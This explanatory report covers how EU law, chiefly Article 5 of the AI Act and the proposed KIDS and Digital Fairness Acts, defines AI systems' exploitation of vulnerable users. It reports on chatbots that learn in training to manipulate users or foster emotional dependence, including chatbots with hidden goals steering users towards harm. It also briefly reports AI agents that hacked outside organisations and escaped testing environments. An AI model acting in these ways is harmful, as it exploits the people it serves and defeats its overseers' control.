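# How regulators define exploitation of vulnerable users by AI systems

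## What does it mean to exploit a vulnerable user?

A company exploits a vulnerable user when it, or a product it runs, uses that person's vulnerability in a way that harms the person or someone else. A vulnerability is any trait or situation that leaves people less able to recognise or resist attempts to influence them, such as being nine years old, having dementia or being three months behind with the rent. Consumer law has forbidden some forms of this exploitation for decades. Since 2025 the European Union has also had a ban specific to AI systems, and several US states have passed laws about chatbots. These laws differ in what they forbid, so a chatbot can break one and comply with another.

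### Persuasion, deception, coercion, manipulation, exploitation

Suppose a man of eighty, recently widowed, walks into a shop that sells hearing aids. The sales assistant persuades him if she shows him his test results, tells him the price and leaves him to think it over. She deceives him if she says the cheaper model has been discontinued when it has not. She coerces him if she takes his old device for inspection and refuses to return it until he signs. She manipulates him if, after the test results fail to convince him, she dwells on how tiring his grandchildren must find him until he buys out of shame. She exploits him if she sells him a second warranty, on top of the one he already has, because she sees that he can no longer follow the figures.

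Researchers at Google DeepMind make similar distinctions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it works only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by playing on a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion removes options. They also distinguish nudging, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level.

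Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as a kind of trickery, and others as a kind of pressure that stops short of coercion, while a minority think no definition will ever cover all the cases. They also disagree about when a nudge is manipulative. The article discusses the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition, good enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

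Exploitation differs from the other four because the word describes what the influencer takes advantage of and leaves open how the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out the philosophers' sense of exploiting people, which is using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. That can be innocent, as when a chess player exploits a gap in the opponent's defence, and it can happen openly. John Locke imagined a merchant who sells anchors for about 100 pounds but charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. The captain knows the price and why it is so high, and he may even be better off for having the anchor. Locke still thought the sale unfair because the merchant charges more on account of the captain's distress.

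A law that requires harm must specify what to compare the captain's position with. He is better off than he would be without an anchor, but 4,900 pounds worse off than if he had paid the ordinary price.

### Four conditions, and which of them a law can drop

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) assesses the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, against an account of manipulation from Marijn Sax's doctoral thesis on health apps. On this account, a manipulator must act intentionally, act covertly, use another person's decision-making to serve the manipulator's own ends, and do so by exploiting some vulnerability, in a broad sense of the word. The shop assistant meets all four conditions. She intends to use the widower's shame, he does not see her doing it, she gets the sale, and his bereavement makes it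 possible.

A law can do without any of these conditions, at a price.

Intent is the element that companies can most easily deny. The 2021 draft required it, covering only systems that exploit a vulnerability "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few vendors would admit to such an aim, and that a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for the harmful use. Legislators then extended the final Act to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A company can therefore break the law by accident, though the Commission's guidelines spare companies whose system had an incidental effect despite proper precautions.

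Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum influentially define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers requiring only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, and finds that this fails on the same kind of example, because parents know exactly what a teenager who nags for a new phone is after. Laws that protect children also have a practical reason not to require that influence be hidden, since a child may see that a game is pushing for one more purchase and still be unable to refuse. The AI Act goes some way in this direction, with a recital that extends protection to people who notice a technique but cannot resist it.

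The 2021 draft based its test on harm to the person or someone else rather than on the manipulator's own ends, so regulators would not have to trace who profited. But this test also permits manipulation that enriches a company without provably harming anyone, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the loophole large enough to leave the ban with little practical effect. Most philosophers agree with them in principle. Hardly any defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since tricking people for their own good still seems to wrong them. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts a person's capacity to deliberate, but may or may not lead to outcome harm, such as a bad investment. The draft's test covers only outcome harm. Some threshold is still defensible because advertisers, charities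 and friends constantly appeal to people's feelings, and a law that caught every such appeal would be unworkable.

A law that doesn't require the user to be vulnerable is a general ban on manipulative design rather than a rule about exploitation. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act contains such a ban for traders' online interfaces, and it would protect every consumer. Most laws that do require vulnerability define it narrowly, by a list of traits or an age limit.

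### How an AI system differs from a fixed interface

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. A typical example is a countdown clock on a booking site that resets when the visitor reloads the page. Someone at the company decided to put the clock there, every visitor sees the same one, and an inspector can take a screenshot of it.

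A chatbot can work out where a particular person is weak. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that a system can infer traits such as suggestibility from a person's data and behaviour. They think there are so many of these traits, many still undiscovered, that any statutory list would soon be out of date. In conversation the system may not need to infer much, because people tell chatbots that they have lost their job or have nobody else to talk to.

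The chatbot can then adapt. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of emotional manipulation in conversations with AI, treats *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026)

 of its title as an influence that preys on weaknesses people share and becomes especially troubling once someone tailors it to an individual. Adaptation also runs in both directions. Franklin and colleagues describe the loop: a system learns what a user prefers, changes how it interacts with that user, and thereby changes what the user goes on to prefer. This makes trouble for any legal test that turns on what people would otherwise have chosen, because after some months of conversation the earlier preferences may no longer be there to compare with.

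Exploitation can also happen without anyone planning it. Developers train these systems by rewarding some outputs over others, which gives a system an incentive to influence people whenever doing so raises its reward. If users reward warmth and agreement, training can produce a chatbot that seems like a friend, even though nobody specified that it should. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions (chatbots used or designed for an ongoing personal relationship), can foster psychological dependence. In such cases somebody chose engagement as the goal, but not necessarily the means of achieving it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which chatbots with a hidden goal steered users towards harmful decisions, although they had no instructions about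 tactics.

If a law requires intent, a court would have to decide whose intent counts. Franklin and colleagues suggest inferring the system's intent from its behaviour. Under their test, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it occurs, predicts that its action will lead there, and would receive more reward from it. This would distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke, but it would require evidence about what a model predicts, which outsiders seldom have. A law based on effects would not need that evidence.

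Some harm also builds up over time, and a regulator who reads one conversation at a time will miss it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises to always be there. Each message looks harmless, but over months they may teach the child to rely on the chatbot in place of other people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made the general point in 2021, comparing it to the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly considers the pattern of a relationship as well as single assaults.

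### Five questions for a legal definition

Anyone who drafts a legal definition of exploitation has to settle five things:

1. Who is protected?
2. What conduct is caught?
3. Must the company have intended it?
4. What effect or harm must follow?
5. Who must prove it?

Some laws protect only people with listed vulnerabilities. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, so it does not protect an adult on the basis of grief alone, though the Act's neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques might. Other laws use an age cutoff, which is easy to state but hard to check online. The proposed Digital Fairness Act is more open-ended. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would add to disability, age and credulity any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's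 judgment.

Conduct may mean a technique, a design feature, a single commercial act such as setting a personalised price, or the relationship a product builds with its user. The definition a regulator chooses determines whether an inspector can examine an existing record, as with a price, or has to reconstruct a relationship from months of messages.

Some laws apply when a company knows that a user is a child, even if it does not intend to harm children. The Digital Fairness Act's rule on personalised pricing would apply only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and it would not oblige traders to collect more data to find out. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this makes the rule narrower than it sounds.

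Laws differ in what effect a practice must have on users before they apply to it. Consumer law blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances, regardless of their effects. For other practices, EU consumer law requires material distortion, meaning influence strong enough to make people act as they otherwise would not have. The proposed EU KIDS Act would cover chatbot features likely to create emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user or displaces human relationships. The AI Act sets the highest threshold, requiring both material distortion and significant harm.

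A broad definition of exploitation may protect few users if exploitation is hard to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that existing EU consumer law requires showing only that a practice was likely to influence the average consumer's decision, not that it changed an actual consumer's decision. The AI Act's guidelines call for a plausible causal link from the technique to the user's behaviour to the harm. With a chatbot, most of the evidence for that link is in conversation logs that the company holds. One remedy is to require providers to assess the risks of their chatbots before release, as the EU KIDS Act would.

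### Which of the laws are in force

The position in December 2026 is as follows.

- The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.
- The EU KIDS Act is a proposal, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026 in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*.
- The Digital Fairness Act is also a proposal, which the Commission announced on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), and it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU consumer law now in force.
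- The United Kingdom's Children's Code, a set of design standards for online services that children are likely to use, has been in force since 2020.
- Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, is long-standing law that the Commission of that name enforces.
- The child safety bills before the US Congress are proposals.
- State chatbot laws are in force in parts of the United States, New York and California among them.

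## What does the EU AI Act prohibit?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most carry few legal duties, systems in sensitive fields must meet detailed requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring. Two of the bans deal with influence over people. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits the harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable for one of three listed reasons.

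The Act defines neither "vulnerabilities" nor "significant harm". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of both terms. It is dated 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. On the web page with the official copies, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission says the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, so a company that follows the guidelines could still lose in court. The guidelines have been available in every official EU language since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

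A practice breaks point (b) only if it meets four conditions together:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

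A plausible causal link must also run from the exploitation to the behaviour and on to the harm.

The condition about markets and use rarely causes difficulty. It covers providers, who develop a system and place it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that a company outside the EU has to comply if people in the EU use its system's output, and that an open-source licence gives no exemption from Article 5. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

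### Whose vulnerabilities count

The European Commission interprets vulnerability broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility. But point (b) applies only if the susceptibility results from membership of one of the listed groups, regardless of how severe the exploitation is.

The age category covers both children and older people. Children are people under 18, and the Commission considers them easy to manipulate because they struggle to judge what is real and what lies behind an AI system's behaviour, and because they readily form attachments to it. The guidelines set no minimum age for older people. They refer to reduced cognitive capacity, with or without dementia, and to difficulty with complicated technology, so a mentally sharp 80-year-old who is comfortable with technology may not be protected under this category.

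Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone from taking part in society on equal terms. A person who is depressed for a few weeks probably does not meet this definition.

The social and economic category is the most loosely defined of the three. Recital 29, which explains points (a) and (b) in the preamble, gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The European Commission adds migrants and refugees, and accepts that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may count. But the word "specific" refers to a legal status or a recognisable vulnerable group, not to circumstances peculiar to one person.

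For that reason, loneliness falls outside point (b). The Commission reasons that anyone may be lonely, so loneliness is not specific in a social or economic sense. A lonely fifteen-year-old who uses an AI companion is protected because of her age, but a lonely woman of forty has no protection under point (b) unless, for example, she is deep in debt and the chatbot exploits that. A lonely man of eighty is a less clear case. The Commission mentions that the isolation of many older people can amplify manipulation, but a regulator would still have to link his susceptibility to his age, and he might be just as susceptible at fifty if he lived alone.

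The woman of forty may still be able to rely on point (a), which protects everybody but requires more proof about method. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below or beyond conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The European Commission's example of psychological harm under point (a) is close to her situation: a companion app whose human-like features and emotional cues make its users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. Where both points could apply, the Commission would choose by the dominant feature of the case. Point (a) takes precedence if the technique would work on anyone, and point (b) if the system targets a listed group or its weaknesses.

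### What it means to exploit

The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively" making use of a vulnerability, so the test is what a system does rather than what the company intended. The system must still make use of the vulnerability. An app that blind people cannot operate, for example, fails to serve them but does not exploit their blindness.

The guidelines' financial example is an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation and may respond out of despair. Postcodes correlate closely with social situation, and the Commission treats targeting by such a proxy like targeting the group itself. It does not extend this to data only loosely connected to poverty, such as someone's phone model, the size of their city or how often they travel. An advertiser who uses such data is outside point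 (b) even if poorer people see more of the advertisements.

If a lender trains a model on skewed records and the model turns out to give unemployed applicants worse terms, the Commission would not automatically call this exploitation, because nobody targeted the unemployed. It may do so if the lender knows that the model unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does not take appropriate corrective measures.

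This exception depends on what the company knew, which seems inconsistent with a ban that requires no intent. The two can be consistent if "effect" replaces intent only in the condition on distortion. The system must still make use of a weakness, and a model that happens to treat a group worse may not be doing that. Unfortunately, under this exception, a lender that never tests for bias has a better defence than one that tests, finds bias and doesn't correct it.

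### Distorting behaviour, on purpose or not

To count as material distortion, an AI system's influence must be substantial enough to undermine free choice, whether or not the company intends that effect. According to the European Commission, the objective of distorting behaviour need not be a human's. The system itself may pursue it as an implicit goal acquired in training. The objective also need not appear in any manual or sales brochure, and it usually will not.

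A regulator also does not have to wait for the effect to occur. It is enough that the system is capable of distorting behaviour and that there are sufficient indications it will, based on scientific knowledge and any available information on how people respond to the system in real life. The Commission adds that the timing makes no difference for addiction-like behaviour, which may take months to develop. Authorities normally assess the effect on the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider a particular individual where the system tailors its influence.

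The distortion requirements in points (a) and (b) differ in that only point (a) requires the technique to "appreciably" impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce that ability, and push them into behaviour that adults outside these groups could defend themselves against. This should make cases about children easier to bring. For example, if a twelve-year-old knows that a game is designed to keep her playing, and keeps playing, nobody has to show that the game confused her.

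The omission of impairment from point (b) also leaves material distortion incompletely defined there. The Commission explains the term under point (a) largely by reference to impaired decisions, then tells readers to interpret it the same way under point (b). Without impairment, little remains of the definition except that the influence must be substantial and that the person would otherwise have acted differently. The Court may have to settle how substantial the influence must be when the person is a child.

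### When harm is significant

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and these often occur together, as when anxiety leads to insomnia. To decide whether harm is significant, the European Commission suggests considering its severity, its context, the cumulative effect of repeated acts, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Death, injury, serious illness and the destruction of property count as significant. Bruises and passing discomfort normally do not, though short-lived effects may count if they recur often.

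Vulnerability determines whether point (b) applies, and it also lowers the threshold for harm, because a loss that an ordinary adult could absorb may be unacceptable for a child or a person on a very low income. Where the evidence is uncertain, the Commission recommends precaution.

The number of victims is also relevant, but the guidelines still require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A shopping assistant that exploited the failing memory of a million pensioners to make each of them overpay by four euros would take four million euros from people the Act is meant to protect. It would probably not break point (b), because no individual would have lost enough.

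The prohibition also covers harm to people other than the exploited user. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that detects discontent among migrants who use it and pushes them towards extremist views and violence against people who may never have used it.

### Linking the exploitation to the harm

Harm that occurs after exploitation may have another cause. The European Commission expects authorities to judge the causal link between the two on objective and scientific criteria, and much of that judgment depends on what the company could have foreseen and what it did about it. As an example of harm without this link, the Commission describes a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider did not know about and could not have discovered through testing.

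In its guidelines, the Commission encourages companies to protect themselves by being open about how a system works and its limits, giving users control over it, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards for safe development. The allowance for incidental manipulation despite proper precautions falls under point (a), but the Commission takes the same approach to causation and foreseeability under point (b). In effect, this adds something like a negligence test to a prohibition that formally requires no fault.

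How much a regulator can prove will also depend on its access to information about the system. The Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but does not say in which direction. Providers have a reason to keep good records if opacity counts against them, but a reason not to if it counts against the regulator.

### Examples on both sides of the line

The easiest of the guidelines' examples is an AI-powered toy that keeps a child interested by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, exploring high shelves or handling sharp objects. The vulnerability is the child's curiosity and liking for rewards, the distorted behaviour is climbing, and the harm is a fall. Each step closely follows the last, and a regulator could observe the whole sequence in an afternoon. The manufacturer need not have intended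 any of this. The effect is sufficient, even if it arose because the software learned that dares hold a child's attention better than puzzles do.

Harm is harder to prove when the AI system is a game. In the European Commission's example, AI analyses how each child plays and then hands out personalised, unpredictable rewards on a schedule meant to produce compulsive use. The harms the Commission lists include lost sleep, worse eyesight, poor concentration, falling school results and social difficulties. These build up slowly, and all of them have other common causes. The Commission assumes in its example that the game is responsible, but a regulator would have to prove it, and the company could point out that many children who have never played the game are also tired. The Commission also stresses that ordinary games, learning apps and AI toys remain lawful.

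The ban covers some AI companions but not others. A system that simulates human emotional responses with children can exploit their vulnerabilities if it fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they stay and distorts their understanding of real relationships. But a companion whose human-like design makes it more engaging is not banned if it avoids other manipulative practices that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The difference depends largely on what happens to users, so an inspector could not always tell from the design alone whether a companion is banned, and a provider will not know until it has studied its users.

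Several other practices are lawful in the Commission's view:

- A bank may use a client's age or financial situation as an input for a loan decision, if it complies with financial, data protection and equality law and designs the system to protect and support vulnerable clients.
- A therapeutic chatbot may even use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it.
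- Advertising is not exploitative by nature, according to recital 29, which also leaves room for lawful medical treatment under certain conditions, such as the patient's explicit consent.

The European Commission's examples of prohibited practices include insurers using AI to charge people on lower incomes more for the same cover, where this exploits their situation and becomes a significant financial burden. This example does not fit well with the others. The customers may understand the price perfectly, and they may need the insurance whatever it costs. The guidelines do not identify the behaviour that the price distorts. Perhaps the distortion is that customers agree to pay, but then every high price charged to a poor customer would distort behaviour, and whether the practice was prohibited would depend almost entirely on the harm condition.

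### How the text changed after 2021

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, was narrower in most respects. It protected groups vulnerable because of age or physical or mental disability, but not because of their social or economic situation. It covered only physical and psychological harm. It also required intent, whereas the final Act covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

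The 2021 draft would not have covered the advertisements for predatory loans, because it did not list poverty as a vulnerability or financial loss as a harm. A lender that set out only to sell loans could also have argued that it never aimed to distort anybody's behaviour. The final text removes all of these obstacles. It also protects individuals as well as groups, which suits systems that adapt to one user at a time.

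Legislators made the ban harder to apply in one respect. The Act requires "significant harm" where the draft required only "harm", and it changes "likely" to "reasonably likely". The final ban covers more people and more kinds of injury than the draft did, but it leaves out milder cases.

### Does the harm threshold leave anything to prohibit?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the harm requirement in 2021, and their objection is stronger now that the harm must be significant. Most commercial exploitation is profitable because it is mild. It takes a small purchase or an extra half hour from each user and seldom ruins anyone. When the damage is psychological, a regulator has to prove harm that is gradual and partly hidden, then show that it came from one product among many in a person's life.

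A related objection is that conduct serious enough to meet the threshold tends to be illegal already. The guidelines' examples under point (b) include scams against older people, grooming, sexual extortion and incitement to violence, which police could already pursue without the Act.

Criminal law mostly applies to the person who commits the fraud or grooming, whereas Article 5 also applies to the company that supplies the AI system. The toy and the addictive game are also not obviously crimes. A manufacturer whose toy encouraged children to climb bookcases might face claims after an accident, but Article 5 applies as soon as harm is reasonably likely, so authorities can act before a child is hurt.

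Defenders of the Act can point to how the European Commission applies the threshold of significant harm. The Commission sets a lower threshold for vulnerable people, recognizes that small effects can add up over time, and treats likely harm as sufficient. Defenders can also argue that other laws should handle milder exploitation. EU consumer law has no such threshold, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits dark patterns in platform interfaces. Article 5 bans practices outright and carries the Act's heaviest fines, so it makes some sense to reserve it for serious cases.

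That division of labour works better for shops than for companion chatbots. Consumer law concerns commercial decisions, and a teenager who spends every evening with a chatbot instead of her friends may not make many. If the harm to her is real but moderate, point (b) probably does not help, and consumer law may apply only to her subscription. The EU KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act try to close parts of this gap. For scams, dangerous toys and predatory lending, the claim that the harm threshold makes the ban ineffective looks overstated. The obstacle in those cases is evidence, and the threshold only adds to what must be proved.

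### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left points (a) and (b) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. It also added two bans. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fine as the older ones, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

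The 2025 guidelines list the generation of child sexual abuse material as an example of harm under point (b), where a regulator would have had to connect it to an exploited vulnerability and distorted behaviour. Point (bb), one of the new bans, requires neither connection, nor proof of significant harm. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a provider breaches it by supplying a system intended to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A tester can check the second condition by trying to produce the material.

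Legislators could in principle rewrite point (b) in the same way, to prohibit systems that foreseeably and reproducibly exploit children unless the provider has adequate safeguards. But an exploitative conversation is much harder to recognise than an illegal image, especially if it becomes exploitative only in its third month.

### Fines and the authorities in charge

Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports. The limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could face at most €1.4 million if it counts as an SME. The 2026 amendment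 extended some of this relief to small mid-caps, the next size of company in EU law, but only for lesser infringements, so a small mid-cap that exploits vulnerable users can still be fined up to €35 million.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for cases where the same company or group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office also has exclusive responsibility where the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Most other cases go to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies in each member state that check products on sale.

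The AI Office supervises a chatbot that a large AI laboratory runs on its own model. A national authority supervises a companion app from a small company that rents the same model, even if the two products behave almost identically. National authorities also supervise dangerous toys, whoever made the model, because the regulation leaves them responsible for products under listed EU safety laws, including toys. If a national authority suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act.

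According to JURIST, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. The AI Office has similar powers and some that bear directly on exploitation. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works, inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and require a company to retain data. The power to require data retention may prove the most useful, because much of the evidence is in conversation logs. The Office can also make a company's promises binding instead of finding an infringement, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It has five years from the infringement, or from the end of a continuing one, to use these powers.

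The Act's penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but according to the law firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR, 2026), the Commission could enforce the rules on prohibited practices through the AI Office only from 2 August 2026. Before that date, member states were responsible for enforcement, and the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the preamble to the amendment that national governance frameworks were late.

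### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced an investigation or fine under point (b) by early December 2026. The best-known cases concern other matters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation, reported in October, into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Euronews calls this the first test of the rules, which suggests that no prominent case about exploitation came before it.

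The Commission has also used other laws in cases that might have seemed suited to the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over the Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. It did so under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One possible reason is that the AI Office could not yet enforce Article 5 and the specific bans on such material did not yet exist.

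A national authority could be conducting an inquiry without having told the public. Once the AI Office reaches a decision on an infringement or binding commitments, however, it must publish that decision, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

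## What would the EU's 2026 proposals add?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already forbids some conduct that is not harmful enough to fall under Article 5 of the AI Act. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and Article 28 requires them to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Neither article requires significant harm. But the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and disseminates it to the public, as Instagram does with photographs. A chatbot that composes a reply for one person does not obviously do that, so many chatbots fall outside both articles. In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would cover more of them. The EU KIDS Act would protect minors, and the Digital Fairness Act would protect consumers of any age.

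### What platforms must do already

Article 28 leaves platforms to work out what a high level of safety requires, so in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists some of the measures they recommend: making minors' accounts private by default, adjusting recommender systems to show minors less harmful content, and switching off features that contribute to excessive use. The guidelines also cover in-app purchases, virtual currencies and some AI features built into platforms. They describe ways to comply but add no new duties. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from Article 28.

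Platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, such as TikTok and Instagram, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create for minors. Early in 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. In April, it preliminarily found that Meta had also breached the DSA by failing to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook. It has also opened formal proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors. Companies can still contest preliminary findings, and Galissaire, writing in late September, reports no final decision against TikTok or Meta.

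Article 25 exempts practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Tricking users into buying something normally falls under consumer law, so Article 25 does not apply to many of the most familiar dark patterns.

How the DSA treats a chatbot depends largely on whether it is part of an online platform. Snapchat's My AI is part of a social network, and Grok, which the Commission investigated under the DSA, is built into X. A teenager can have the same conversations in a standalone companion app that isn't an online platform. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, describe such products as in a regulatory grey zone under both the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank,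 considers existing EU regulation insufficient for AI companions and sets out three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act.

### What Article 14 would require of chatbots

The EU KIDS Act would turn some of the DSA guidelines into binding rules and extend rules of this kind to online games, app stores, AI companions and "general conversational chatbots". Article 14 contains the specific rules for companions and chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to do the following:

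- avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- refrain by default from using information from a minor's past conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before putting the system on the market and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would not have to do the monitoring;
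- give parents tools to enable and control access for children under 13.

Article 14 would also prohibit social networks, video-sharing platforms and games from automatically activating a chatbot for minors, displaying it prominently to them or encouraging them to use it. Opting out would have to be easy.

The first of these duties is much easier to breach than Article 5 of the AI Act. A regulator would not have to show that the chatbot distorted anyone's behaviour or that a child suffered serious harm, because dependence itself counts as the harm and need only be likely. In the case of the teenager who spends her evenings with a chatbot, the question under Article 14 would be whether its design was likely to make minors emotionally dependent on it.

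The term "system behaviours" could also cover something a chatbot learned to do in training, such as begging children to stay, even if nobody at the provider planned it.

Roeingh stresses that the proposal targets design choices that can turn companionship into dependency and leaves companionship itself lawful. The text is therefore narrower than the description given by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said that chatbots would no longer be able to play the role of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Under the proposal, a chatbot could comfort a child who has quarrelled with a friend, and perhaps even have a name and a personality, if its design was not likely to make children dependent.

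Roeingh also notes that the distinction between companions and general chatbots has little legal significance, because the same duties apply to both. Regulators would therefore not have to decide which category a product belongs to. Many people use a general-purpose chatbot for both homework and company, and its provider could not avoid the rules by calling it an assistant.

These duties would apply by default, so a provider would have to treat every user as a minor until age assurance establishes that the user is over 18. Adults who decline an age check might therefore have a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations. A senior EU official told Euractiv that chatbots would have to use some form of age assurance, which could mean inferring age from behaviour or bank card information.

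### Age limits and parental controls

The published proposal sets three age tiers for social media and video-sharing platforms. Children under 13 generally could not have accounts, except for guardian-controlled access to some video services made for young children. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini-account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and could use it for at most an hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open accounts themselves, and the design rules would protect them until they turn 18. The European Commission says a single age across the EU would replace different national rules.

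None of these tiers applies to AI companions, although others had recommended age limits for them. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that MEPs called in 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. In July 2026, a report ordered by the Commission advised against letting children under 13 use companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The Commission's proposal partly follows that advice by giving parents control over access, but it sets no minimum age. A nine-year-old could therefore lawfully use a companion if her parents had enabled it.

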